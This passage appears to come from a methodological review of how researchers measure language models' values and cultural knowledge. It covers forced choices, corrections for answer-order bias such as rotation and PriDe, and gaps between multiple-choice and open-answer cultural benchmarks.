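The claim that models use a fixed letter as a strategy is less well supported. An ordinary bias towards "A" would also show up mainly in close comparisons, and averaging over both orders would improve the fit in that case too. A 50–50 split does not show whether the model considers two outcomes equally good or cannot compare them. Slightly improving one outcome could help to tell these apart. An extra $10 on one side should decide the choice if the model considers the outcomes equally good, but may not if it cannot compare them.

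### The argument from forcing

Röttger and colleagues object to drawing conclusions from a side that a model takes only under pressure. Their argument has the following steps:

1. By default, the model does not take a side.
2. The researcher's question or instruction makes it take one.
3. A side that a model takes only for this reason does not show a value.
4. The forced answer therefore does not show a value.

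The claim that models take no side by default holds for some models and questions but not for others. Without forcing, GPT-4 in early 2024 gave no valid answers, while Mistral 7B version 0.1 gave 47 out of 62. In Mahajan and colleagues' test, some models chose between two values about half the time even though they could have answered neutrally. The claim does not apply to those answers, even if it applies to others from the same questionnaire. The default also depends on the task, since a model that declines to rate a proposition may still argue for one side in prose.

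Forcing a choice also does not always work. When it does, a researcher can check whether it also changes answers that weren't neutral by comparing the questions on which the model takes a side both with and without forcing. For example, a model might agree with a proposition without forcing but disagree when the instruction mentions a lost job.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a forced choice can reveal a model's values. One reason to think it can is that developers may have trained the model not to state preferences it still has. A civil servant who declines to discuss politics at work may have firm opinions, and offering "no preference" on a form would not reveal them. Similarly, GPT-4o's answers could be 100% neutral because it learned a rule for answering questions about the value of human lives. If it also answered "No preference" to a choice between saving one life and saving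 a thousand, a learned rule would be the more likely explanation.

Tam provides some evidence of reticence in the chat-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated Republican from Democratic tweets, and strengthening it could make the model write more partisan text. Tam found that the chat-trained model's scores along this direction covered less than a quarter of the range seen in the version without chat training. Tam concludes that chat training disconnected the model's knowledge of partisanship from its output without erasing that knowledge.

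However, a model can know how partisans write without having a political preference. The version without chat training described abortion access as a right and Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, as a disaster. It continued each sentence in a voice that suited that sentence, so the side it took varied. Removing this model's trained neutrality might therefore reveal an ability to write as either party rather than a hidden allegiance to one. The trained neutrality is also part of how the chatbot actually behaves for the people who use it.

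Another reason to take forced answers seriously is that a model sometimes has to choose in practice. A model that ranks job applications, for example, must place some above others. If it favours one of two equally good groups in 55% of 10,000 close decisions, it picks that group 5,500 times and the other 4,500 times. The same model might call the groups equal on a questionnaire with a neutral option, and that answer would not reveal the preference.

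This is a good reason to force a choice when the model will also have to choose in actual use, but the test should then resemble that use. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations that cause concern and limiting any conclusion to those situations. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to this by having GPT-5.2 choose between groups of one to ten people in visa processing and emergency triage, and measuring how far added context shifts the choice. A preference between two pieces of news about the world is weaker evidence about such decisions. Mazeika and colleagues also asked for choices in free text, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, so the forced preferences carried over to some extent, though only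 to another hypothetical question.

Consistent forced answers also need an explanation, even if they don't reflect values. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and several changes in wording, layout and labels, which would not happen if the answers were pure noise. But none of these changes added a neutral answer, and many of the 500 outcomes are easy to compare, such as receiving $10 or $500,000. The utilities can therefore fit the answers well overall even if the model has weak or no preferences on the harder comparisons, including those between countries.

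A model could also rank countries consistently without believing that some lives are worth more. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt doesn't set a starting point, so each model assumes its own. A model that assumes cancer is already cured, for example, would place little value on news of a cure. Similarly, a model might favour news of lives saved in a poorer country because it assumes people there have less access to treatment. Mazeika has also said that the ratios move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer. The ranking may therefore describe models less accurately when they reason first, which would matter for any system that reasons before it acts.

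Part of the dispute is about the word "value". Mazeika and colleagues use it as decision theory does, where any complete and transitive set of preferences has a utility function, however those preferences arose. By this definition, consistent forced answers can show a value even if the model would have declined to choose when allowed to. Khan and colleagues look for preferences that stay the same when the question format changes, and GPT-4o's ranking of countries fails that test. A researcher can serve both purposes by asking each question with and without a neutral option, and reporting how often the model was neutral separately from the side it took when forced.

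## Correcting for answer order within multiple-choice tests

Answer order can distort a model's measured values, but researchers can reduce this effect while keeping multiple-choice questions. They can rotate or reverse the fixed list of answers, ask again and average the results, so that a constant preference for a position or letter benefits every answer equally. Survey researchers randomise answer order in questionnaires for people for the same reason. Fixed answers also allow direct comparison with human data. If 79.2% of Czech respondents say that family is "very important", a model can be asked to choose from the same four-point scale. Free text has to be scored before it can be compared, and scoring can introduce errors that reordering can't remove. On this argument, researchers should keep multiple-choice questions and ask them more often.

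The argument depends on how well the corrections work. The table compares the cost of seven of them for a question with n options.

| Correction | Queries per question | With four options | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in every possible order | n! | 24 | No |
| Rotate the options | n | 4 | No |
| Reverse the scale | 2 | 2 | No |
| Estimate the preference for each label and divide it out (PriDe) | n for a sample of questions, 1 for the rest | 4 or 1 | Yes, or many repeated replies |
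| Remove the labels | 1 if the model writes out its choice | 1 | Only if the researcher compares the options' probabilities |
| Score each whole answer | n | 4 | Yes |
| Read the written reply instead of the first token | 1 | 1 | No |

### Asking in several orders

The most thorough correction is to present the options in every order and average the results for each option. This takes 120 queries for a five-option question and more than 3.6 million for a ten-point scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore stopped at 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at 50 for OpenAI's models, where they had to pay for every query.

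Rotation, also called cyclic permutation, needs only n queries for n options. Each option appears once in every position and once under every letter, so a constant preference for a position or letter cancels out. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of n orders with this property worked about equally well. On a rating scale, however, rotation produces orders that no survey of people would use, such as one that runs from "rather important" down to "not at all important" and ends with "very important".

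Reversing the scale keeps its steps in order and takes two queries, however long the scale is. But it only swaps the first position with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Suppose a model has no opinion and picks the four positions 40%, 20%, 10% and 30% of the time. Averaging over both directions gives the four answers 35%, 15%, 15% and 35%, which looks like a polarised population, while rotation gives 25% each. The mean answer is at the midpoint either way. Reversal is therefore adequate for comparing averages but can distort the distributions that similarity scores use.

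These three methods need only written answers. Commercial services rarely disclose token probabilities, so Didenko and colleagues conclude that reordering is the only workable correction for models that return just text.

### Combining the orders

In the earlier two-option example, a model preferred one option by 0.55 to 0.45 on content alone and had a prior of 0.6 for label A and 0.4 for label B. The option's probability was 0.65 when it came first and 0.45 when it came second. The plain average of the two is about 0.55, which is very close to the true preference. The researcher can also average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

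listed first: ln(0.647 / 0.353) = 0.606,

listed second: ln(0.449 / 0.551) = −0.205,

average: 0.201, which converts back to a probability of 0.55.

The bias cancels exactly because it adds ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 to the log-odds in one order and subtracts the same amount in the other.

Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give clearly different results when the bias is strong. If a model has a prior of 0.9 for A and a preference of 0.8 for one option, that option's probability is 0.97 when it comes first and 0.31 when it comes second. The average of the probabilities is 0.64, while averaging the log-odds still gives 0.80. Averaging probabilities can thus make a model with a clear preference look undecided. Zheng and colleagues found that rotation made the distributions much more even in practice and overturned some answers in which the models had been confident.

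Log-odds are harder to use with written answers. If the model always picks the same option in one order, the estimated log-odds are infinite. If the researcher records only the most likely answer in each order, the results don't show the 0.55 preference, because the model picks one option in the first order and the other in the second.

### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe to avoid asking every question n times. The researcher first takes a small random sample of the questions, for example 5%, and asks each of them in all n rotations. The prior for label i on a sampled question is

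prior(label i) = exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ),

where Lᵢ is the average of log P(label i) over the rotations. Across the rotations, every option appears under label i exactly once. The model's preferences among the options therefore contribute the same amount to each Lᵢ and drop out of the division, which leaves the prior.

In the two-option example, label A has a probability of 0.647 in one order and 0.551 in the other, and label B has 0.353 and 0.449. The geometric mean across the two orders is 0.597 for A and 0.398 for B. Scaled to sum to 1, these means equal the priors of 0.6 and 0.4.

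The researcher then averages the priors over the sampled questions, asks each remaining question once, and divides each label's probability by its prior. This gives 0.647 / 0.6 = 1.078 for the option listed first and 0.353 / 0.4 = 0.882 for the other, or 0.55 and 0.45 after scaling them to sum to 1. For 200 four-option questions, 10 of them sampled, PriDe takes 10 × 4 + 190 = 230 queries, compared with 800 for full rotation.

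Most of this saving disappears without token probabilities. The service that ran gpt-3.5-turbo did not return them, so Zheng and colleagues approximated each distribution with 100 sampled replies. At that rate, the 230 queries require 23,000 replies.

Across the 20 models tested, PriDe reduced selection bias more than rotation did with the same small amount of computation, and the estimated priors changed little whether the sample contained 2% or 20% of the questions. Priors from one subject area also worked reasonably well in another, with a slight loss of accuracy when the areas were very different. All these tests had answer keys and answer lists of equal length. A values questionnaire that mixes yes/no questions with four-point and ten-point scales would need a separate prior for each kind of list, and might have few questions for estimating each one.

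### When the assumptions fail

PriDe and the log-odds average both assume that the order of the options does not affect the model's preference between their contents. PriDe also assumes that one average prior fits all the questions. This second assumption is doubtful, because dividing out a fixed prior in Ok and colleagues' tests prevented some flips but caused new ones.

The first assumption can fail if a model judges later options against earlier ones. Suppose that its preference for an option is 0.55 when the option comes first but 0.70 when it comes second. With the same prior of 0.6 for A, the researcher observes probabilities of 0.65 and 0.61. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.63, which lies between the two preferences. PriDe estimates the prior for A at 0.52 rather than 0.6, so the model's label bias looks much smaller than it is.

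With two options, a researcher cannot detect the error from the data, because one prior and one preference can always explain the two measured probabilities. With four options, the researcher can test whether the decomposition fits, because the four rotations provide twelve independent probabilities and the decomposition has only six unknowns.

Counterbalancing remains useful when the decomposition fails. An average over all orders still describes how the model answers when every order counts equally, and it does not depend on the order a questionnaire's designers happened to choose. But the researcher can no longer interpret the average as the preference the model would have if order had no effect.

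### Changing how the model answers

Removing the labels greatly reduced the bias of gpt-3.5-turbo, but it leaves position bias in place and can make a model's answers worse. When Zheng and colleagues tested open models without labels, by comparing the probabilities of the options' full texts, accuracy usually fell, so they advise against the method. Didenko and colleagues reported accuracy losses of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA. A value survey has no correct answers, so a similar loss of quality would go unnoticed.

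Scoring whole answer sequences was the method least affected by answer order and labels in Shen and colleagues' World Values Survey tests. It requires the probability the model assigns to text the researcher supplies, which a service that returns only the most probable next tokens does not provide. OpenAI's service returned the top five tokens when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it, and later the top 20. That is usually enough to read the probabilities of the answer labels, but not to score a sentence the model would not have written.

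Researchers can also ignore the probabilities and read what the model writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested this on MMLU with four chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They told the models to reply with a single letter, then trained a classifier on 2,000 hand-labelled replies to find the chosen option in the text. The table shows how often the most probable label at the start of the reply differed from the written choice. It also shows how much the answers varied when the researchers shuffled the options, measured as entropy (0 if the answer never changes, 1 if it is split evenly between two options).

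| Model | First token differs from text | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Text answers were much steadier than first-token answers in models where the two often disagreed. In the two models where they disagreed on more than half the questions, text answers also had less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Part of the selection bias researchers had measured therefore came from misreading the answer. But text answers still varied, with an entropy of 0.56, equivalent to an 87% to 13% split between two options. Researchers who read the text should therefore still counterbalance the order of the options.

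Refusals complicate the comparison between a model's text answers and the first-token method. On MMLU's questions about moral scenarios, Llama 2 7B showed no selection bias in its text only because it refused all 895 questions. The first-token method still assigned an answer to each one. A bias score for a value survey therefore means little without the number of usable answers.

Software can also prevent unusable answers. In "restricted choice", the model fills in a short form, and the software blocks every token that would not lead to one of the listed options. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared this with seven other methods. Ten open models received descriptions of individual respondents from American and German surveys and predicted each person's answers, mostly their vote, in 32 million simulated responses. Each question appeared in four versions,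 with the options in original or reversed order and with or without letters or numbers as labels. The table shows the agreement between the four versions as Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted to valid options | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
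| Restricted choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then restricted choice | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Model states a percentage for each option | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free text, which the same model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

In the larger models, restricted choice was almost as stable as free text and needed far less computation. No method was stable in the smallest models. Having the model state percentages worked best for matching the spread of answers within a group.

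Ahnert and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to tests of a model's own values. Their prompts often contained strong clues, such as a respondent's party, and a model is less likely to change its answer when the prompt nearly determines it. They also point out that perfect agreement is not always desirable, because a short description of a person often leaves several answers plausible.

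### Repeating a question or reordering it

With a fixed number of queries, a researcher can ask a question repeatedly in one order or divide the queries among several orders. In the two-option example, 100 replies with the favoured option first would give an average of 65%, with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Fifty replies in each order would give 55%, with a standard error of 4.9 points. Counterbalancing removes a 10-point bias here with almost no loss of precision. Collecting 1,000 replies in the first order would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points but leave the 10-point bias in place.

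More generally, if a researcher uses k orders with r replies in each, the error variance is roughly

variance = (variance between orders) / k + (variance between replies) / (k × r).

Extra replies reduce only the second term, whereas extra orders reduce both. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment that compared the two approaches using language models to judge other models' answers. Counterbalancing did slightly better with both models tested. GPT-4 reached 62.5% agreement with counterbalanced samples and 60.9% with repeated ones for the same $6.38, while ChatGPT reached 58.7% and 55.6%. They also cite a statistical model by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

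Repetition is still necessary when replies vary. Libovický found that a stable average difference from a population required about 100 sampled replies, and a stable comparison of whole distributions required several hundred. A researcher can spread these replies over the different answer orders. At a temperature of 0, most repeats add little information. Didenko and colleagues collected at least 30 replies per question from each of twenty models at this setting, or more than 6,000 per model, and calculated that each model's replies were typically worth only about 227 independent answers.

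### Nearly random answers after correction

Correcting for answer order can also show that there was little to measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a government survey on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. When they averaged over the answer orders, the models without chat training gave nearly equal probability to every answer to every question. Chat-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of the American population. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were still closer to an even split than to that data.

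The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, and many had no chat training. A language model has neither a sex nor health insurance, so an even split on these questions does not show that it lacks values. Averaging over all answer orders also makes the results more even. A model that always picks A comes out exactly even, and one with a strong positional bias looks more undecided than it is, as in the example with 0.64 and 0.80.

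Their explanation of similarity scores also applies to opinion surveys, however. When they repeated the analysis with the questions and populations that Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had used, models again appeared most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. A model that gives each of the four answers to the family question 25% expresses no preference, but it looks more Czech than Iraqi because almost everyone in Iraq answered "very important". It scores 0.59 against Czechia and 0.51 against Iraq.

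This could explain why Santurkar and colleagues found that models without chat training were most similar to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. These groups have the most evenly spread answers in their categories. Three large chat models, Llama 2 70B and two versions of Llama 3, did not follow the pattern before correction. A study that reports which population a model resembles should therefore also report the similarity score between an even split of answers and each population.

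Later work suggests that corrected answers are not always random. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4o's choices still followed a largely consistent ranking after they were averaged over both option orders. The larger models in Ahnert and colleagues' tests predicted votes far better than a random draw from the survey's answers would. Near-uniform answers are therefore best documented for models without chat training and for questions about personal facts.

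### Stable rankings and unstable scores

A benchmark can rank models consistently even if their scores depend heavily on the questions. Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval, published in September 2026, to test this. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible actions. Half contrast sacred with secular values, and half contrast obedience with "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality. These are the two axes on which the World Values Survey's researchers map countries. Each scenario belongs to one of seven themes and gives the model one of four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, or judging what someone else did. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the secular or emancipative action.

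They ranked twenty models separately within each role and each theme. For eleven of the models, they also compared English with Russian and a temperature of 0 with the developer's recommended setting. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W. For m rankings of n models without ties,

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 1/m if they are random.

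| What varied | Number of rankings | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 |
| Language | 2 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 |

All eight figures are clearly above chance, but the rankings agree mostly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, whereas T-lite, a Russian model, ranked anywhere from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis.

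Absolute scores varied much more. Averaged over the models, the share was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else, a gap of more than 22% of the scale. Across themes, it ranged from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family. Different roles and themes use different scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain some of this variation. Either way, a statement such as "this model is 70% emancipative" means little unless the mix of questions is also reported.

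GYROval's main test kept the answer order fixed, so it does not show that the rankings would hold if the order changed. A pilot with both orders found no substantial effect, but the remaining records do not include the pilot's size or the models it covered. The secular or emancipative action came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios in which an automatic check could identify it. A model that tends to choose second options would therefore score higher in every role, theme and language. Such a bias would make the rankings look more stable, so the high concordance cannot rule it out. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat part of the test with both orders.

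### Errors that reordering cannot remove

Counterbalancing does not remove acquiescence. In a 2026 study summarised by Didenko and colleagues, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 chat models. People who agree with a scale's ordinary statements tend to disagree with its reversed ones, and the correlations between the two ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. Models that agreed with the ordinary statements tended to agree with the reversed ones too, with correlations from +0.61 to +0.81, and this pattern held when the researchers flipped the ends of the scale. General response habits accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9 to 16% in people's.

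Reordering the answers also doesn't correct for the effect of how a model generates its reply. Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the Mistral model described earlier. Each model answered both with and without reasoning first. The table shows the mean squared difference between the models' answers in English and the American averages, so lower values mean a closer match.

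| Model | Number only, most probable reply | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, most probable reply | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Sampling brought every model closer to the American averages, with or without reasoning. Part of this improvement may be arithmetic, because an average of many replies can fall between two points on the scale, as a population's average does, while a single reply cannot. When Libovický sampled the replies, reasoning reduced the difference further in three models but doubled it in EuroLLM. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning when models predicted other people's answers. Libovický recommends reasoning and sampling partly because they resemble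 how people use chatbots. This is a better argument than closeness to a population, because a setting that brings a model's answers closer to Americans' does not necessarily measure the model's values more accurately.

The Mistral results also show that a model can come close to human averages without matching how people's answers correlate. Suppose half of a population wants religion to play a larger role in society, and half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. A model can match both figures whether the two views always occur together in its replies or never do. Libovický therefore treated each of a model's conversations as one respondent, calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, and measured how far the results were from the human ones. In every setting, the models' correlations were further from those of the human populations than the populations'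 correlations were from one another.

In several settings, the models' answers to different questions were more strongly correlated than people's. The overall strength of the correlations was about 1.66 in people, 2.80 in the Mistral setting with the best averages, and 3.33 in Qwen when it gave only sampled numbers. Llama 3 came close to the human strength, at 1.70, when it reasoned first, but its correlation table was still 1.29 away from the American one, so its correlations were between different pairs of questions. Reordering the options corrects each question's average separately, which does not ensure that the correlations become more like people's. Libovický tested no model above 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

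## Multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge

A multiple-choice test always lists the correct answer, so it measures whether a model can recognize that answer rather than recall it unaided. This problem affects knowledge questions in particular, and reordering the options cannot correct it. A user who asks a chatbot what to bring to a wedding in Morocco usually gives it no list to choose from, so the chatbot has to recall the answer.

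### How the options give the answer away

A multiple-choice test might ask about an invented town: "In the fishing port of Saltmouth, what do neighbours leave on the doorstep when a child is born?" The options are a car battery, a small wooden oar, a loaf of bread and a tax form. A model that has never encountered the custom has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. If it rules out the car battery and the tax form as implausible presents, its chance rises to 50%. If it then picks the oar because the question mentions a fishing port, it gets the answer right. Without the options, the same model would probably suggest flowers or food.

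Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested how far such matching can go on *CulturalBench*, their benchmark of 1,696 questions in English about 45 countries and regions. They turned each country's name and each option into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with related meanings, and always picked the option closest to the country's name. This got 40.4% of the questions right without using the question itself, but it doesn't show that chatbots use the same shortcut.

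Test designers have a standard correction for blind guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among n options, then

observed score = k + (1 − k)/n,

k = (observed score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

A score of 60% on four-option questions becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 47%.

The correction is too small if the model guesses better than chance. If it can always eliminate two of the four options, its guesses are right half the time, and a score of 60% is corrected to (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50, or 20%. If it guesses by matching the country's name and is right 40.4% of the time, the corrected score is 33%. The original score alone does not show which correction is right.

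Other evidence suggests that shortcuts matter less than this. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared the accuracy of ten models on multiple-choice questions with and without flaws. Accuracy on questions with shortcuts was similar or mixed once the comparison accounted for how models had found the answer from the options alone. Models were less accurate on questions that broke two or more rules of good question writing, so a multiple-choice score can be too low as well as too high. The paper concludes that writing errors are the most important flaw to fix.

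### Splitting a question into four statements

Chiu and colleagues made lucky guesses less likely by turning each question into four true/false questions, one for each option. In the Saltmouth example, the model would have to judge separately whether "a car battery", "a small wooden oar", "a loaf of bread" and "a tax form" were correct answers. It gets credit only if it judges all four correctly. Guessing true or false at random succeeds with a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 6.25%, instead of 25%.

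Scores were much lower on the true/false version than on the multiple-choice version. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models tested, fell from 89.6% to 61.4%. The weakest, Aya-8B, got 28.7% on the true/false version. Correcting for guessing reduces o1's scores to 86.1% and 58.8%, which are still 27 points apart, so blind guessing explains almost none of its drop.

The scoring rule explains much more. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability p⁴. A model with p = 0.885 would score about 61.4%. So o1 may have judged almost nine statements in ten correctly, and its score does not mean that it doesn't know 39% of the customs.

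The chance level of 1/16 also assumes that a model guesses "true" and "false" equally often. On a question with one correct option, a model that guesses "true" with probability q succeeds with probability q(1 − q)³, which peaks at 10.5% when q = 1/4. A model that calls every statement false scores zero, even though it judges three of the four correctly. A model that acquiesces and calls every statement true also scores zero. The true/false version keeps models from benefiting by comparing options, but it makes their scores depend on how readily they say "true".

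Comparing the options can also be legitimate. Some people in Saltmouth might bring bread. A model that sees bread next to the oar can tell which answer is intended, but if it sees bread alone, it has to decide how common a custom must be before the statement counts as true. Chiu and colleagues give the same human score, 92.4%, for both versions. The people who checked the questions saw all four options together, so this score may overstate how well people do when they judge each option alone.

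In the true/false version, models did much worse on the 142 questions for which at least four of the five people checking agreed on more than one correct option. For example, both chopsticks and spoons can be right for a question about which utensils people in China usually use. Models averaged 20.9% on these questions and 49.6% on those with a single correct option. For people, the difference was only 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on one typical answer. Models also did better on North America, averaging 57.9%, than on South America and Eastern Europe (41.5% each) or the Middle East (37.8%).

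### The same content with and without options

A true/false statement still contains the answer, so it does not test recall. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, tested models on everyday life in 16 countries and regions, both with and without answer options. They wrote 500 question templates on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and had about five local people answer each one. In the short-answer version, a model's reply is correct if it matches any of their answers. In the multiple-choice version, which is only in English, the correct option is the most common local answer, and the wrong options are answers people in other countries gave to the same question.

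On short-answer questions in the local language, the 16 models tested averaged 79.2% for the United States, 50.8% for Iran, 21.2% for Northern Nigeria and 12.2% for Ethiopia. They scored higher on multiple choice, but the pattern across countries was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98 between average scores on multiple choice and on short answers in English. In 2024, multiple choice was therefore good enough to identify the countries on which the models were weakest, but not to measure how rarely they could answer correctly without being given options.

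A more recent research competition extended the dataset to more places. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 7* that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 92.7% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers in the new data. The table gives its scores for ten places, in per cent, and the drop from multiple choice to short answers, in percentage points.

| Place and local language | Multiple choice, English | Short answer, English | Short answer, local language | Drop, English | Drop, local language |
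|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria (Bulgarian) | 99.2 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 39.0 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 84.9 | 43.4 | 31.2 | 41.5 | 53.7 |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 93.2 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.2 |
| Ecuador (Spanish) | 99.2 | 61.2 | 53.2 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 94.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 36.1 | 29.7 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 89.0 | 54.0 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 22.6 |
| Sweden (Swedish) | 92.4 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 33.4 | 30.8 |
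| Ireland (Irish) | 91.1 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 31.1 | 50.1 |
| France (French) | 97.4 | 67.4 | 78.6 | 30.0 | 18.8 |
| Australia (English) | 90.3 | 72.0 | – | 18.3 | – |

The drop was largest for Morocco in Arabic and Ireland in Irish, at more than 50 points. It was smaller in French and Japanese because the model did better in those languages than in English. This agrees with Myung and colleagues' 2024 finding that models generally did better in the local language than in English if the local language was widely used online, and worse if it was not.

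Multiple choice also separates these places less well than it did in 2024. Across the ten places in the table, the correlation between multiple-choice scores and scores on short answers in English is only about 0.45. Australia has the third-lowest score on multiple choice and the highest on short answers. One likely reason is that most multiple-choice scores are above 90%, which leaves little room for differences.

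The drop is partly due to causes other than failed recall. Guessing is a minor one, since correcting for it lowers the multiple-choice average only from 92.7% to 90.3%. The choice of questions probably matters more. For the original multiple-choice version, Myung and colleagues removed questions that did not apply in some country or had no typical answer there, and they attribute the higher scores to this. For the extended version, local annotators also marked for removal any question with more than one correct option. The short-answer version contains more of the questions on which local people disagree. Strict scoring of short answers also adds to the drop.

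Training on the test questions can also inflate scores. The original questions have been public since 2024, and some teams in the competition got perfect scores on the Chinese ones. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some newer models were trained on the original questions, so they report their main results on the new data.

In *Beyond MCQ*, Bhatti and Alam (2025) kept the content closer to identical. They started with multiple-choice questions about the culture of the 22 Arab countries, including 2,000 in the test set. The questions were written in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language that Arabic speakers share. They used GPT-4.1 to turn each question and its correct option into an open question with a reference answer, and to translate the material into English and the Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi dialects. They left out questions that make no sense without their options,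 such as those that begin "Which of the following".

Bhatti and Alam tested eight models, including GPT-5 and several built for Arabic. Open questions were harder for the models than multiple choice, especially in the dialects. The models built for Arabic did well on multiple choice but poorly on open questions, so a developer who relied on multiple choice would overrate them. Part of the difficulty with dialects may come from the translation, because the models answered automatic translations of the questions. Native speakers had rated samples of these translations at 4.1 to 4.8 out of 5.

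*MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly large drops for Malaysia, but its experiment does not test recall. The researchers wrote 1,326 questions in Malay about arts, clothing, customs, entertainment, food and religion, each in two versions. A typical item has four statements about traditional food, two of them true. In the ordinary version, the model picks from combinations such as "I and III". In the version the researchers call open-ended, it gets the same statements and has to name the true ones itself. In other items, it has to put events in order or match garments with states.

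| Model | Ready-made combinations | Model forms the combination | Same, with a fixed output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 38.4% | 41.0% |
| SEA-LION 70B | 64.2% | 37.9% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 37.2% | 2.9% |
| MaLLaM Tiny | 61.4% | 18.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.7% | 19.4% | 18.1% |

All 14 models scored lower, by 17.3 to 42.7 points, when they had to form the combination themselves instead of choosing a ready-made one. Four statements give 15 possible combinations, so the chance of a lucky guess falls from 25% to 6.7%. With ready-made combinations, a model that is unsure about only one of the four statements can also often find the right answer by elimination.

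MaLLaM Tiny, a model made for Malaysia, had the largest drop, but almost half of the drop came from how the model formatted its answers. When Hew and colleagues required a fixed output format, its score rose from 18.7% to 38.2%. DeepSeek-V3 could not follow the format, and its score fell to 2.9%. The questions and the models' knowledge of Malaysia stayed the same, so these changes reflect how well a program could read the answers.

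### Proposed repairs and their costs

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) make the broadest case against multiple choice in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*. They distinguish validation, in which a model judges answers it sees, from generation, in which it produces one. Models are inconsistent across the two, so a good score on validation is weak evidence about generation. Users mostly want generation. Balepur and colleagues estimate from a published collection of ChatGPT conversations that users ask the model to evaluate or compare something in only 7.2% of requests. Yet multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks OpenAI reported for GPT-4 and 79% of those on a widely used leaderboard.

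They also argue that questions with a single correct option are poorly suited to subjective topics such as culture. They cite Palta and colleagues, who found that for questions about everyday social situations, people rated one of the supposedly wrong options as the most plausible more than 20% of the time. They also cite education research, which finds that students can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without fully understanding the subject, and that gaps in their understanding show up when they answer in their own words.

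Balepur and colleagues first propose removing the options and asking for a short answer. They also propose keeping the options but having the model explain its choice. In the Saltmouth example, a model might pick the oar and explain that people in ports own boats, which would suggest that it had inferred the answer from the town's description. However, as they point out, an explanation is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. They suggest using explanations to give partial credit where several answers are defensible.

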